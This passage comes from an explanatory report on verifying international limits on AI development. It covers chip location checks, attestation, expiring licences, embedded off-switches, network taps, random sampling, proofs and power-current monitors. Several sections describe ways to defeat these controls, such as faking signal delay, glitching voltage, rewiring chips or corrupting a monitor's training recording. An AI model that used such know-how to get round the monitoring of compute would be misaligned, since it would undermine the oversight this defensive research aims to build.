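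That reassurance fails if a covert project steals a finished model, because it then skips the training that the thresholds are meant to limit. It could also use distillation, training its own model on the answers of a better one. Larsen lists both as open questions, along with whether governments could act soon to make covert projects much less viable. People at the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about these projects while writing Plan A, and still do. Larsen thinks more work could significantly improve the analysis, which makes this a promising topic for a newcomer.

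A slow project also becomes more dangerous the longer a limit lasts. It could achieve little during a one-year slowdown, but a halt lasting decades would give it time to overtake the leading companies unless someone found it.

### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that chips kept away from dangerous research would still be available for it if the rules collapsed. In the Plan A scenario, governments pause software progress around 2030 while the world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the pause broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year before this growth would take about two weeks. In 2040 it would take less than a day.

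Companies would also have a store of published algorithms that the deal had forbidden them to use. Any country that suspected a rival of preparing to use them would be tempted to use them first.

Plan A addresses this by having each side put its data centres, chip factories and robots where the other could destroy them. Davidson doubts that this would work. A government might have only days to detect a violation and respond, and it might not want to. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed its data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return. If China joined the race instead, both countries would keep their data centres. Davidson compares this unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, where the threat of retaliation discourages an attack, because here it would discourage China from enforcing the deal.

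The objection is weaker for people who think alignment is close to impossible. Davidson points out that if an unregulated race is already 99% likely to end in extinction, making it a hundred times faster can hardly make things worse. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to prevent an explosion has much more to lose if the deal fails.

Reallocating compute also leaves the potential for rapid AI progress after a cap, though much less of it. A company that had moved half its chips to serving customers could move them back as soon as the cap ended, and would probably have bought more in the meantime.

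Larsen replies that a version of Plan A could limit the amount of compute instead of the algorithms, which would also be easier to enforce. Davidson leans towards starting that way, because governments can always allow more chips later but would find it very hard to make anyone destroy existing chips. Limiting compute also has drawbacks. Davidson thinks progress through larger models is probably safer than progress through new algorithms, partly because people can read the larger models' reasoning, and new algorithms leak to covert projects more easily than hardware does. For engineers, such a limit would make factory monitoring and chip tracking more urgent than audits of how each company uses its compute.

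## Limits built into chips

Chips could do some of the work of inspectors. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress estimated in the Center for Humane Technology interview that inspectors would have to make around 10,000 visits a year to be 90% confident that the world's roughly 20 million AI chips were where they should be. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, makes about 3,000 a year. If chips could confirm their location over the internet, many of those visits would be unnecessary. If they also stopped working without a regulator's permission, governments could enforce a limit in places that inspectors rarely reach.

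### Checking location by signal delay

To check where a chip is, a verifier first sets up landmark servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the landmark times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal takes *T* milliseconds each way, the chip is at most *D* kilometres away, where

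*D* = 200 × *T*

If a chip's reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has taken 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. If a chip replies to a landmark server there within 2 milliseconds, it is no more than 200 km away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would need at least 45 milliseconds to reply over fibre.

The result is only an upper limit on the chip's distance, because internet traffic takes detours. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank study, gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km instead of the direct 7,500. Radio signals can also travel faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious verifier would assume that signals move at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond. When IAPS applied this assumption to real response times, it found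 that the stricter test would often, perhaps more than half the time, fail chips that were close by.

An owner can add delay to make a chip seem farther away than it is. IAPS cites attacks that shifted a device's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. Faking a short delay is harder, unless the owner extracts the chip's secret key and installs it in a machine near the landmark. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes a defense against this, based on the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips. The maker could record each chip's fingerprint before selling it, and landmarks could later check that the chip produces the same fingerprint.

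Satellite positioning would be more precise, but anyone can fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment. IAPS thinks software alone could add delay-based checks to chips, and that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Ansari rates this version as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Fist says Nvidia has now implemented it. Kellerman reports in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that a start-up has programmed an Nvidia H100 to exchange signals with Google data centres around the world.

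### Attestation

Attestation is a signed report on the state of a chip. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 during manufacture. When the chip starts up, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The chip can then use this key to sign a record of its firmware and settings, and an outsider can check the signature. A company could use the same equipment to show that it ran a particular program without publishing the program.

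An attestation report does not show where the chip is (*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, 2026), and it gives no information about chips that the owner keeps out of the scheme. Attestation makes it harder to falsify a record of what ran, but it does not stop a developer from running something else without a record (Petrie and Aarne, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025). A verifier therefore also needs a reliable inventory of chips.

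In early 2025, Nvidia's version worked only within a single server. A year later, Ansari still thought such tools were better suited to checking one chip than to checking a training run across thousands of chips, though Nvidia had said it would extend them. Ansari considers basic attestation near-term but thinks attestation that could withstand a government with physical access to the chip still needs research.

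### Licences that expire

Under a scheme called offline licensing, a chip works properly only while it holds a valid licence, which is a file with a regulator's digital signature. Governments could halt AI development by not renewing licences. Ansari reports that in a version RAND researchers described in 2024, a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence runs out. Ansari also notes that Intel already sells a product called Intel On Demand that unlocks features in a similar way.

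Whether slowing unlicensed chips to 1% speed is enough depends on the compute limit. Under the earlier assumptions, 290 chips at full speed can reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement in 100 days, so 29,000 unlicensed chips could reach it in the same time at 1% speed. A large data centre with no valid licences could therefore still break that limit, but it would need almost three million chips to reach 10^26 FLOPs in 100 days.

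A licence also has to cover groups of chips. One chip performs about 10^21 FLOPs in a month, so a thousand chips with ordinary one-month licences could together reach 10^24. To prevent this, the regulator would have to know which chips were working together and add up their operations. H100s already contain counters that could help total the operations, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering against someone determined to cheat.

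Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might add licensing to existing chips. Because the chips accept only signed firmware, the manufacturer would have to help. Ansari judges that hardware-enforced licensing still needs research.

### Limits on links between chips

The chips in a large training run have to exchange data very quickly. RAND's "Fixed Set" proposal would let each chip communicate at full speed only with an approved group and slow its links to every other chip. An earlier suggestion from a US government consultation was to cap outside links at 1 gigabyte per second. Current network cards can carry about 100 gigabytes per second. Customers could still run finished models on small groups of chips, but would struggle to combine the groups for a large training run.

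Developers are learning to train models over much slower links. Ansari describes one project, INTELLECT-1, whose scattered computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. He also describes start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and leading models have far more. Ansari also cites research that spread large-scale training over links with about a hundredth of the usual capacity, which is roughly what a cap of 1 gigabyte per second would leave.

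Nobody has published an analysis of which cap would block leading training runs and still allow legitimate work. Ansari calls limits built into the chip speculative, though data centres could limit the size of their clusters from outside the chip much sooner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing licensing and fixed sets in the near term, but expresses doubt that link limits will remain useful for long.

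### Off-switches throughout the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of independent "security blocks" across each chip, so that an attacker cannot get around the licence check by defeating a single component. Each block controls circuitry that the chip needs. It generates a random number that the regulator must include in the next licence, which prevents the owner from reusing an old one. The block also counts down an allowance as the chip runs and shuts off its circuitry when the allowance reaches zero.

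According to Ansari, a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use fewer than 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an H100, or less than 0.5%. Ansari suspects that the blocks would have to be larger to include defences against attackers who recover a chip's secrets by measuring its power use.

A different design puts the security in one well-protected place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" to monitor the data entering and leaving the chip. This processor could block work that broke a rule, or certify that a model had used fewer than a certain number of FLOPs without revealing the exact number. Owners could agree to let a group of governments set the rules jointly. Attempts to open the enclosure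 would wipe the chip's keys and could destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

Few prototypes have followed. Petrie and Aarne mention one that checks workloads by measuring power use. A Princeton thesis, Forzani (2026), describes a kill switch that disables or slows a chip when a trusted outside monitor sends it an encrypted 64-byte message. Ansari found in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured either Petrie's off-switches or the guarantee-processor design, or tested them against physical attack.

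### How long new chips would take

| Mechanism | Could it reach existing chips? | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location by signal delay | Yes, through software | Near-term |
| Attestation | Yes, if they have the secure hardware | Near-term; needs research to withstand governments |
| Expiring licences | Perhaps, through signed firmware | Needs research |
| Link limits | Only from outside the chip | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside |
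| Embedded off-switches | No | Needs research |
| Guarantee processor | Partly, as an added component | Needs research |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add new security hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would remain useful for leading AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a transition started now would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Ansari similarly estimates six to eight years or more. Governments can impose such changes because chipmaking is highly concentrated, which might last until about 2032 on Ansari's pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on the optimistic ones.

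Fist gives a shorter minimum of two years, but he assumes the design is already finished. Manufacturers fix a design about a year before production begins, and it would take at least another year for the new chips to provide most of the world's compute. Even then, the old chips would still exist, and someone who wanted to break an agreement would look for them.

These estimates also depend on rapid growth, because new chips make old ones obsolete only if companies keep buying new ones. A halt that stopped chip production would leave the world with the chips it already had. Governments that wanted off-switches in most chips would have to require them years before a halt, or let factories keep making secure chips during the halt and exchange them for old ones.

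### Whether a government could break the mechanisms

The owner of a chip can tamper with it in a laboratory. Ansari expects companies that want to avoid a fee or a reporting rule to look mainly for software flaws, which signed firmware and similar protections can in principle prevent. Well-funded criminals could disturb a chip's voltage as it checks a signature, so that it accepts a false one. A government could open the chip, probe its circuits and rewire them with an ion beam.

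That kind of work is slow, and Ansari doubts that even a government could do it to thousands of chips. Flaws that every chip shares are more dangerous, whether accidental or inserted at the factory, because discovering one defeats the protection on all of them. Intel's protected enclaves, which serve a similar purpose on ordinary processors, have had many such flaws. RAND's researchers found that the security features on current AI chips, which Nvidia built to protect cloud customers from one another, do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

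The strength of protection needed depends on whether the government breaking the treaty wants to hide it. A government that cheats secretly has to avoid leaving signs of tampering. Seals and cameras like those the IAEA uses might be enough to deter it, since altering a few chips would gain it little and altering thousands would be hard to hide. Seals would not deter a government that is leaving the treaty openly. To stop it, the chip's enclosure would have to detect the attack and disable the chip before the government could bypass the controls.

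Small security processors with this kind of protection have existed for decades. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices on the market had the highest rating under the US government's standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although somebody had broken an older IBM model. It is unclear whether they could withstand an attack by a government, and engineers would have to adapt the enclosure to AI chips, which give off much more heat. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security thinks it would take well over a year to harden such mechanisms against capable attackers. Fist says a system built from today's chip features could work but would be "extremely brittle".

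### Whether rivals could trust the same chip

China would have good reason to suspect that an American chip contained a hidden means of spying or sabotage, and the United States would suspect that a Chinese monitoring device contained a hidden way to cheat. Neither country could rule this out by reading the other's design documents, because the factory might not have followed them.

Petrie and colleagues would deal with this by keeping the part both sides have to trust small and publishing its design. Each side would pick chips at random, take them apart and compare them with the published design. If 1% of chips had an altered processor, a random sample of 300 would have a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of including at least one. The inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration, and if a factory altered every chip in the same subtle way, they might miss it however many chips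 they opened.

Another option is to use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority result, so that no single manufacturer could falsify it. Petrie and Aarne warn that more suppliers could also mean more opportunities for sabotage. Because the AI chip's design would remain a trade secret, they would place the guarantee processor on the path that data takes in and out of the chip, where it could check the work without relying on information from the chip about what it did.

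Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. They hoped it would be deployed at large scale by 2027, in time for the current wave of data-centre construction. As of 2026 there is no manufactured chip to test, so most of those data centres will be built without it.

### Objections from industry and civil libertarians

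Nvidia opposes any remote control over its products. Its statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the American government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found flaws that outsiders could have exploited, and customers lost confidence in it. Nvidia argues that a kill switch would create the same kind of central weakness.

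Supporters of location checks can reasonably reply that such checks do not require a kill switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that the American bill to require location verification forbids one. IAPS adds that its system would let owners prove where their chips are without letting anyone monitor them unilaterally. People who want chips to enforce a halt cannot give the same reply, because an expiring licence is effectively a kill switch. Thieves who stole the regulator's signing key could license any chip they liked, and a long enough failure of the licensing service would stop every chip that relied on it.

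Commercial damage is another worry. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chip buyers might ordinarily pay 1–2% more, and 5% more if regulations required it, but foreign customers may care more about control than cost. Kellerman describes European concern that relying on American chips would be much riskier if the US government could track them or switch them off. CNAS (2024), the think tank where Egan works, recommends exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. Manufacturers could then gain customers by adding the features, but only in countries that would otherwise face restrictions.

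Civil libertarians object to the power these tools would give governments. One early critic, struct (2024), compared them to the software locks that publishers put on films and music, which also restrict how owners use what they have bought. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, accept that careless designs could increase surveillance and suppress legitimate work. But they note that high-end AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules could leave almost all computers unaffected.

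Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a significant potential for abuse and would reduce it by requiring several major governments to approve every rule. This would make it harder for one government to use the system against its opponents at home or abroad. It would protect less against something all of those governments wanted, such as keeping smaller countries dependent on them. Chips that only produce evidence avoid much of the danger, because the owner decides whether to share the evidence and nobody else can turn the chip off.

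### China's own chips

American restrictions give China a reason to make chips without American controls, and a kill switch would strengthen that reason. Ansari describes a game-theoretic study that found very strict export controls can speed up a rival's own chip development.

How soon China could do without foreign chips is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to China, or about 5.5%. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports allegations that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If so, much of Huawei's supply came from outside China. Neither figure measures what Chinese factories can produce, which matters more for the next few years. Ansari cites some assessments that China is generations behind in chipmaking equipment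 and others that its newest chips are approaching the performance of recent Western ones.

Export controls become less effective as Chinese production grows, because they affect only chips that other countries sell. A treaty could cover Chinese chips too, if China agreed to build in the same mechanisms or let others add them afterwards. But any country that can make its own chips could gradually leave the treaty by producing new ones without the mechanisms, so the treaty would still need inspectors at the factories.

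### Export control and a halt

Limits built into chips are much closer to being useful for export control than for enforcing a halt to AI development. The United States can require location checks without China's agreement, and smugglers usually want to avoid attention. A check that wrongly fails some honest owners is still worthwhile if it helps investigators decide where to look. It would not reveal what a chip was computing, but investigators don't need to know that to enforce an export ban.

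To enforce a halt, chips would have to block forbidden work even when their owner was a government with a good laboratory. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include limits on links between chips, four include kill switches, and fewer still include firmware licensing. Inspectors could enforce a halt by cutting power to monitored sites, so these mechanisms would mainly be useful for letting permitted work continue. Governments might accept a halt more readily if hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models.

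Licences could also limit the damage if a halt collapsed. Suppose a government expelled the inspectors from data centres with a million chips, but could not break the licensing hardware. Petrie and colleagues suggest, as an example, that chips might need an update every three months. If the licences had three months left, the chips could complete about 31 training runs of 10^26 FLOPs before they stopped. With one day left, they could complete only a third of one. Short licences are therefore safer in a crisis, but the regulator's service would have to work every day for as long as the halt lasted.

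Fist says that many people at the leading companies expect AI capable of designing its own successors within 18 months, and no mechanism that needs new chips could be widespread by then. For an agreement within a year, Fist would combine the features already on chips with human inspections. An engineer who thinks that alignment is nearly impossible and dangerous systems are that close could do more by improving location checks, firmware and attestation than by designing a better off-switch. Work on the off-switch makes more sense for someone who expects a slowdown first and a long halt later.

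## Checking what a data centre is running

Counting the chips in a data centre does not show what they are computing. Researchers describe a prover, which runs the data centre and declares its workloads (the computing jobs on its chips), and a verifier, which has to confirm the declaration for the other side. Copying everything on the machines would make this easy, but no company or government would allow it, because the copy would include customers' data and the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run the model.

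If a model's weights are public, anyone can run a copy and compare its answers with a supplier's. Cankaya mentions a tool that does this for Kimi, a Chinese model, but warns that it can make the problem look solved when it is not, because outsiders have no copy of a proprietary model to run.

The agreement determines what the verifier must confirm. Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, gives examples in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. A prover might claim that certain chips only run finished models, that the model on them has passed agreed tests, or that a training run is following agreed code and data.

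### From training records to layers of checks

Yonadav Shavit published the first detailed plan in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Each chip would occasionally store a hash of the weights it was working on. A hash is a short string computed from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The prover would keep a transcript of every training run, including the code, the data and saved versions of the model. Inspectors would later pick some chips at random, read their hashes and check that the transcripts accounted for them, partly by repeating short stretches of training. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could train on chips the inspectors didn't know about.

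Both sides would have to trust the chips' own records, which is hard for the same reasons as trusting any limit built into a chip. Later researchers therefore combined several kinds of evidence. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart considered whistleblowers, secure hardware and outward signs of a workload, such as power use and network traffic. They warned that a determined cheater could probably defeat checks based on outward signs, particularly as algorithms improved.

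*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposed six layers of verification. One relies on security features in the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. If each layer had a 50% chance of missing a violation and the layers were fully independent, all six would miss it one time in 64. The layers would not be fully independent in practice, because a government that could frighten one potential whistleblower could probably frighten the rest. Baker and colleagues also pointed out that a verifier can confirm that everyone is obeying a technical rule without learning whether the rule makes AI safer.

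*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how hard checking would be, and still concludes that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint work by Chinese and Western researchers, also treats verification as layered. It discusses approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure as complements to one another, and says that the mechanisms vary in maturity.

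### Network taps and a secure cluster

Many researchers now favour a design that monitors the cables instead of modifying the chips. It is meant to work between great powers that do not trust each other's chips. Cankaya reports that participants in the Berkeley workshop mostly agreed on its outline. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, describes it in detail.

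1. The prover arranges its chips in groups that can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. For running finished models, a group can be as small as a few hundred chips.
2. A network tap on each cable copies the passing traffic, computes hashes of it and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The prover stores the traffic itself.
3. The prover declares what each segment of traffic was, for example a customer's questions and the answers that a particular model gave.
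4. The verifier picks some segments at random and asks to check them.
5. The prover puts the stored data for those segments into a secure cluster inside its own facility. The cluster confirms that the data match the hashes, runs the declared program again and compares the result with the recorded output.
6. The cluster sends out an answer in a form both sides agreed beforehand, such as "pass" or "fail".

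The verifier chooses the segments after it receives the hashes, so the prover cannot rewrite the record to suit the choice. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheating prover would have to anticipate what that software might detect.

The prover might worry that the verifier's tap is sending out secrets along with the hashes. An optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre, gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover computes the same hashes and confirms that they match the tap's. The signal also passes through the prover's equipment, which retransmits it to remove anything hidden in its timing or form. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the hashes arrived unchanged. Both sides have to inspect the splitters, but a splitter contains no software or logic, so inspecting one is far easier than proving that a processor has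 no hidden functions.

The secure cluster is harder to protect because it has to run large models on complicated hardware. One safeguard is to have a powerful machine compute the answer from the inputs without access to the answer the prover declared. Even if someone has tampered with the machine, it can't just copy the declared answer. A small, simple device that the verifier trusts then compares the two answers.

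Limiting how much data leaves the cluster protects a model's weights better than it protects training methods. Suppose a leak could carry at most 1,000 bits per second. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, would take about 250 years to leak. A 3,000-character description of a new training method would take 24 seconds. The cluster is therefore a greater risk to a company with valuable algorithms than to one whose main asset is a very large model, and the company with valuable algorithms would want the outgoing messages to be very short.

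The design's main advantage is speed. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres, whereas manufacturers would need several years to bring new security features into general use. The equipment is meant to be installed within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. However, the taps need cameras or guards to prevent tampering, and they are designed to catch a party that wants to hide its cheating. If a government openly expels the inspectors, the taps can only show that monitoring has stopped.

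### What random checks can catch

The verifier can check very little of the work and still catch most cheating, by the same arithmetic as for opening a random sample of chips. If 1% of the declared segments are false, 500 random checks find at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

The number of checks needed depends heavily on the share of false segments, as the table shows, but not on how much work the data centre does. Five hundred checks are as informative about a billion segments as about a million.

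| Random checks | Chance of catching it if 1% is false | Chance of catching it if 0.1% is false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

A small share of chip time can matter in a large data centre. If the site has 200,000 chips and 0.1% of their time goes to forbidden training, that equals 200 chips working full time. Under the earlier assumptions about chip speed, they would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement in about 145 days. To have a 95% chance of detecting the training in that time, the verifier would need about 3,000 checks, or about 21 a day.

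The calculation assumes that the prover cannot predict or influence the choice of segments, and that a check always detects a false segment. If checks detected only half of the false segments, the chance of success with 500 checks would still be about 92%, down from 99.3%.

False alarms could do more damage. An honest segment can fail its check because a bit flips by accident or the comparison software has a bug. If this happened to one honest segment in a thousand, 500 checks of honest segments would have a 39% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Treating every failure as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, but a verifier who dismissed them all as faults would never catch a violator. The parties would have to test the system until they knew its usual errors, and agree in advance on how to investigate a failure.

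The assumption most likely to fail is that the declared segments cover everything the prover's chips do. Random checks of those segments cannot detect chips outside the scheme or work that is never declared. The AI Futures Project's optimistic estimate is that governments could keep the unmonitored share of the world's compute down to about 0.1%. If so, slowing hidden training on monitored chips by more than a factor of a thousand would add little, because a cheater could train faster on the unmonitored ones.

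### Getting the same answer twice

Running a program again proves little if honest runs can give different answers, as runs of AI models often do. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the answer to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A model does billions of such sums, and a tiny difference can occasionally make it choose a different word.

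The order of the sums depends on the chips, the software, how the model is spread across machines, and how many requests the system processes together. Only the number of requests normally changes while a finished model is running, and recording it takes one whole number for each pass through the model. Researchers have used this information to predict the exact outputs of four kinds of Nvidia chip by simulating them in software on an ordinary processor, so the verifier would not always need the same hardware as the prover. The slowdown from making results reproducible also looks tolerable. The AI company Thinking Machines reports about 5%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek describes it as minimal.

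Another option is to accept small differences and look for large ones. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) computes compact fingerprints from the intermediate numbers inside a model as it answers. A verifier with the same model can check these fingerprints up to 100 times faster than the model produced the answer, because a model generates text one piece at a time but can process a finished text all at once. Such checks can reveal that a supplier has secretly substituted a cheaper model. Requiring an exact match is safer against a government that is trying to hide training, because the government could exploit any difference the verifier tolerates.

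Amodo is building a pilot system that combines these parts. It puts network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and checks their output with DiFR, a method of comparing recorded answers with a trusted recomputation. Amodo is also working on hashing network traffic, analysing power use and wiping memory. Wiping fills a rack's memory with random data and tests that the data are there, which would clear anything the prover had not declared. In an early trial, wiping one rack took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. That is too slow and too incomplete for routine use, though excluding the slower storage drives from the monitored racks might cut the time to under an hour.

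It is unclear how well the whole system would resist a capable opponent. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* judged that the prototypes of the time were probably too weak to slow training much, though its author later concluded that engineers could develop stronger measures at short notice. Amodo's article also describes a more demanding test by Lucid Computing, a start-up that has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. Because that team controls the test plan and publishes the equipment's failures to detect cheating as well as its successes, the results should be more persuasive than a developer's tests of its own device.

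### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could make the secure cluster unnecessary. The prover first publishes a commitment to a model, which works like a hash of its weights. The prover then produces a proof that the committed model gave a particular answer to a particular question. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights, and the verifier's hardware never has to process the prover's data.

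The difficulty is how much computation the proofs take. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported in February that the best proof systems were thousands of times slower than running the model, and called them infeasible for large models. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, a common design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it needs about 70 to 95 times the chip time of normal inference. An answer that took ten seconds of chip time would need a further 12 to 16 minutes for its proof.

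That rules out proving every answer, since each chip serving customers would need 70 to 95 more chips to produce the proofs. But if the verifier asked for a proof of one randomly chosen answer in 10,000, the additional work would be less than 1%. A company that answered a billion requests a day would then supply 100,000 proofs a day, many more than the 500 in the earlier example. Even the older systems may have been fast enough for random checks. zkLLM, for example, took about 13 minutes of chip time to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, so 500 proofs would have taken less than five days on a single chip. Researchers who dismissed the method as needing too much computation may have been thinking of proving every answer.

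Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve mainly as protection for users, who otherwise cannot tell whether a routing service or an attacker has substituted a different model. It adds that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Other groups have published proof systems that cover a model's whole computation, such as the one in *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026). *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that participants at a workshop in May thought current methods could already prove which version of a model was running.

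Proving where an answer came from doesn't show what else the chips were doing that day, so a treaty verifier still needs taps or sensors to establish that the declared answers account for the chips' work. Programmers can also make mistakes when they translate a model into a form the proof system can handle, and such mistakes have let people prove false statements without anyone noticing. Anthropic offers formal verification as a reason to trust its system.

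Reducing the computation the proofs require is a mathematical problem with an obvious measure of success, so AI systems may soon take over this part of the verification work.

### Measuring electric current

Power sensors can help detect undeclared work. A chip needs electricity for whatever it does, and an outsider can measure the current without the operator's help. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a Rogowski coil, a loop that goes around a power cable, to record 23.4 hours of current from a graphics processor while it was idle, training a model or running a finished one.

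Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to only the permitted activities, idling and inference. The monitor flags anything that does not resemble these activities, so it needs no examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training that the operator had tried to hide among permitted work, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds.

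These results are much better than Scher and Thiergart's warning about outward signs would suggest. But Kimpson designed both the disguises and the detector, so a team that wanted to beat the monitor might think of something Kimpson did not.

The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If 10,000 chips each produced false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day. They could probably reduce this a great deal by having the monitor raise an alarm only after a suspicious pattern has lasted, say, an hour. The delay would matter little because a large training run lasts weeks. Inspectors could also use alarms just to decide which segments of network traffic to check.

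A more serious weakness is that the monitor learns what permitted work looks like from a recording that the operator could corrupt. The monitor could then miss hidden training and raise no alarm on permitted work, so nobody would have reason to suspect a fault. An incomplete recording causes an obvious failure. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the processor was declared idle. To prevent corruption, inspectors would have to supervise the recording themselves, and probably repeat it whenever the operator changed its models or software.

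Current measurements can reveal gaps in a declaration, though they do not show which model is running. Suppose a prover's declared answers would keep its chips busy 60% of the time, but the sensors show them busy 95% of the time. The 35-point difference may come from inefficient software or from undeclared work, so the verifier would know to investigate. The auditors in Lifland's disclosure scheme would need a check of this kind.

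### Inference only, or training too

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into verifying training. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) distinguishes two approaches. Inference-only verification checks that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models, which could support a worldwide pause on training. Training verification checks that a training run obeys agreed restrictions, such as a limit on FLOPs. It is arguably harder, but would let some training continue.

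Inference is easier to check than training partly because it involves much less communication. In training, racks of chips exchange updates to the model over internal networks that may carry around four terabytes per second from each rack. A rack that only answers questions may need a few megabytes per second. The AI Futures Project has proposed removing the internal network and limiting the remaining traffic. At 10 megabytes per second, one full update to a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day to send. Better training methods could make this restriction less effective over time, as with limits on links between chips.

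Inference also divides into small, separate pieces. A model's answer depends on its fixed weights and the text it received, and even a million tokens (short pieces of text) take up only about two megabytes. Training on a trillion tokens needs about a million times as much input. Daniel Reuter and colleagues proposed in 2026 that a verifier should require every declared piece of work to be reproducible from a small input with little computing. The verifier could then rule out large training runs without reading the prover's code, and it has no other simple way to tell what kind of program is running if it cannot see the program.

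Training runs are harder to divide. The taps would have to surround the whole cluster or handle the much faster traffic inside it, and someone would have to decide whether the training was allowed. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang say that no technical tool for verifying training exists, so rules based on training compute depend on what companies report. They propose zero-knowledge proofs and estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months. If work began now, the proof of concept would be ready around the end of 2029, the year the governments in the Plan A scenario reach their deal.

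The AI Futures Project recommends verifying inference first and adding training later. Lui wrote on 1 December 2026 that people who work on verification seemed increasingly interested in prioritising inference, and cautioned against relying on it solely or mainly, whether technically or politically. She did not argue that inference-only verification is useless or that the field should go straight to verifying training instead.

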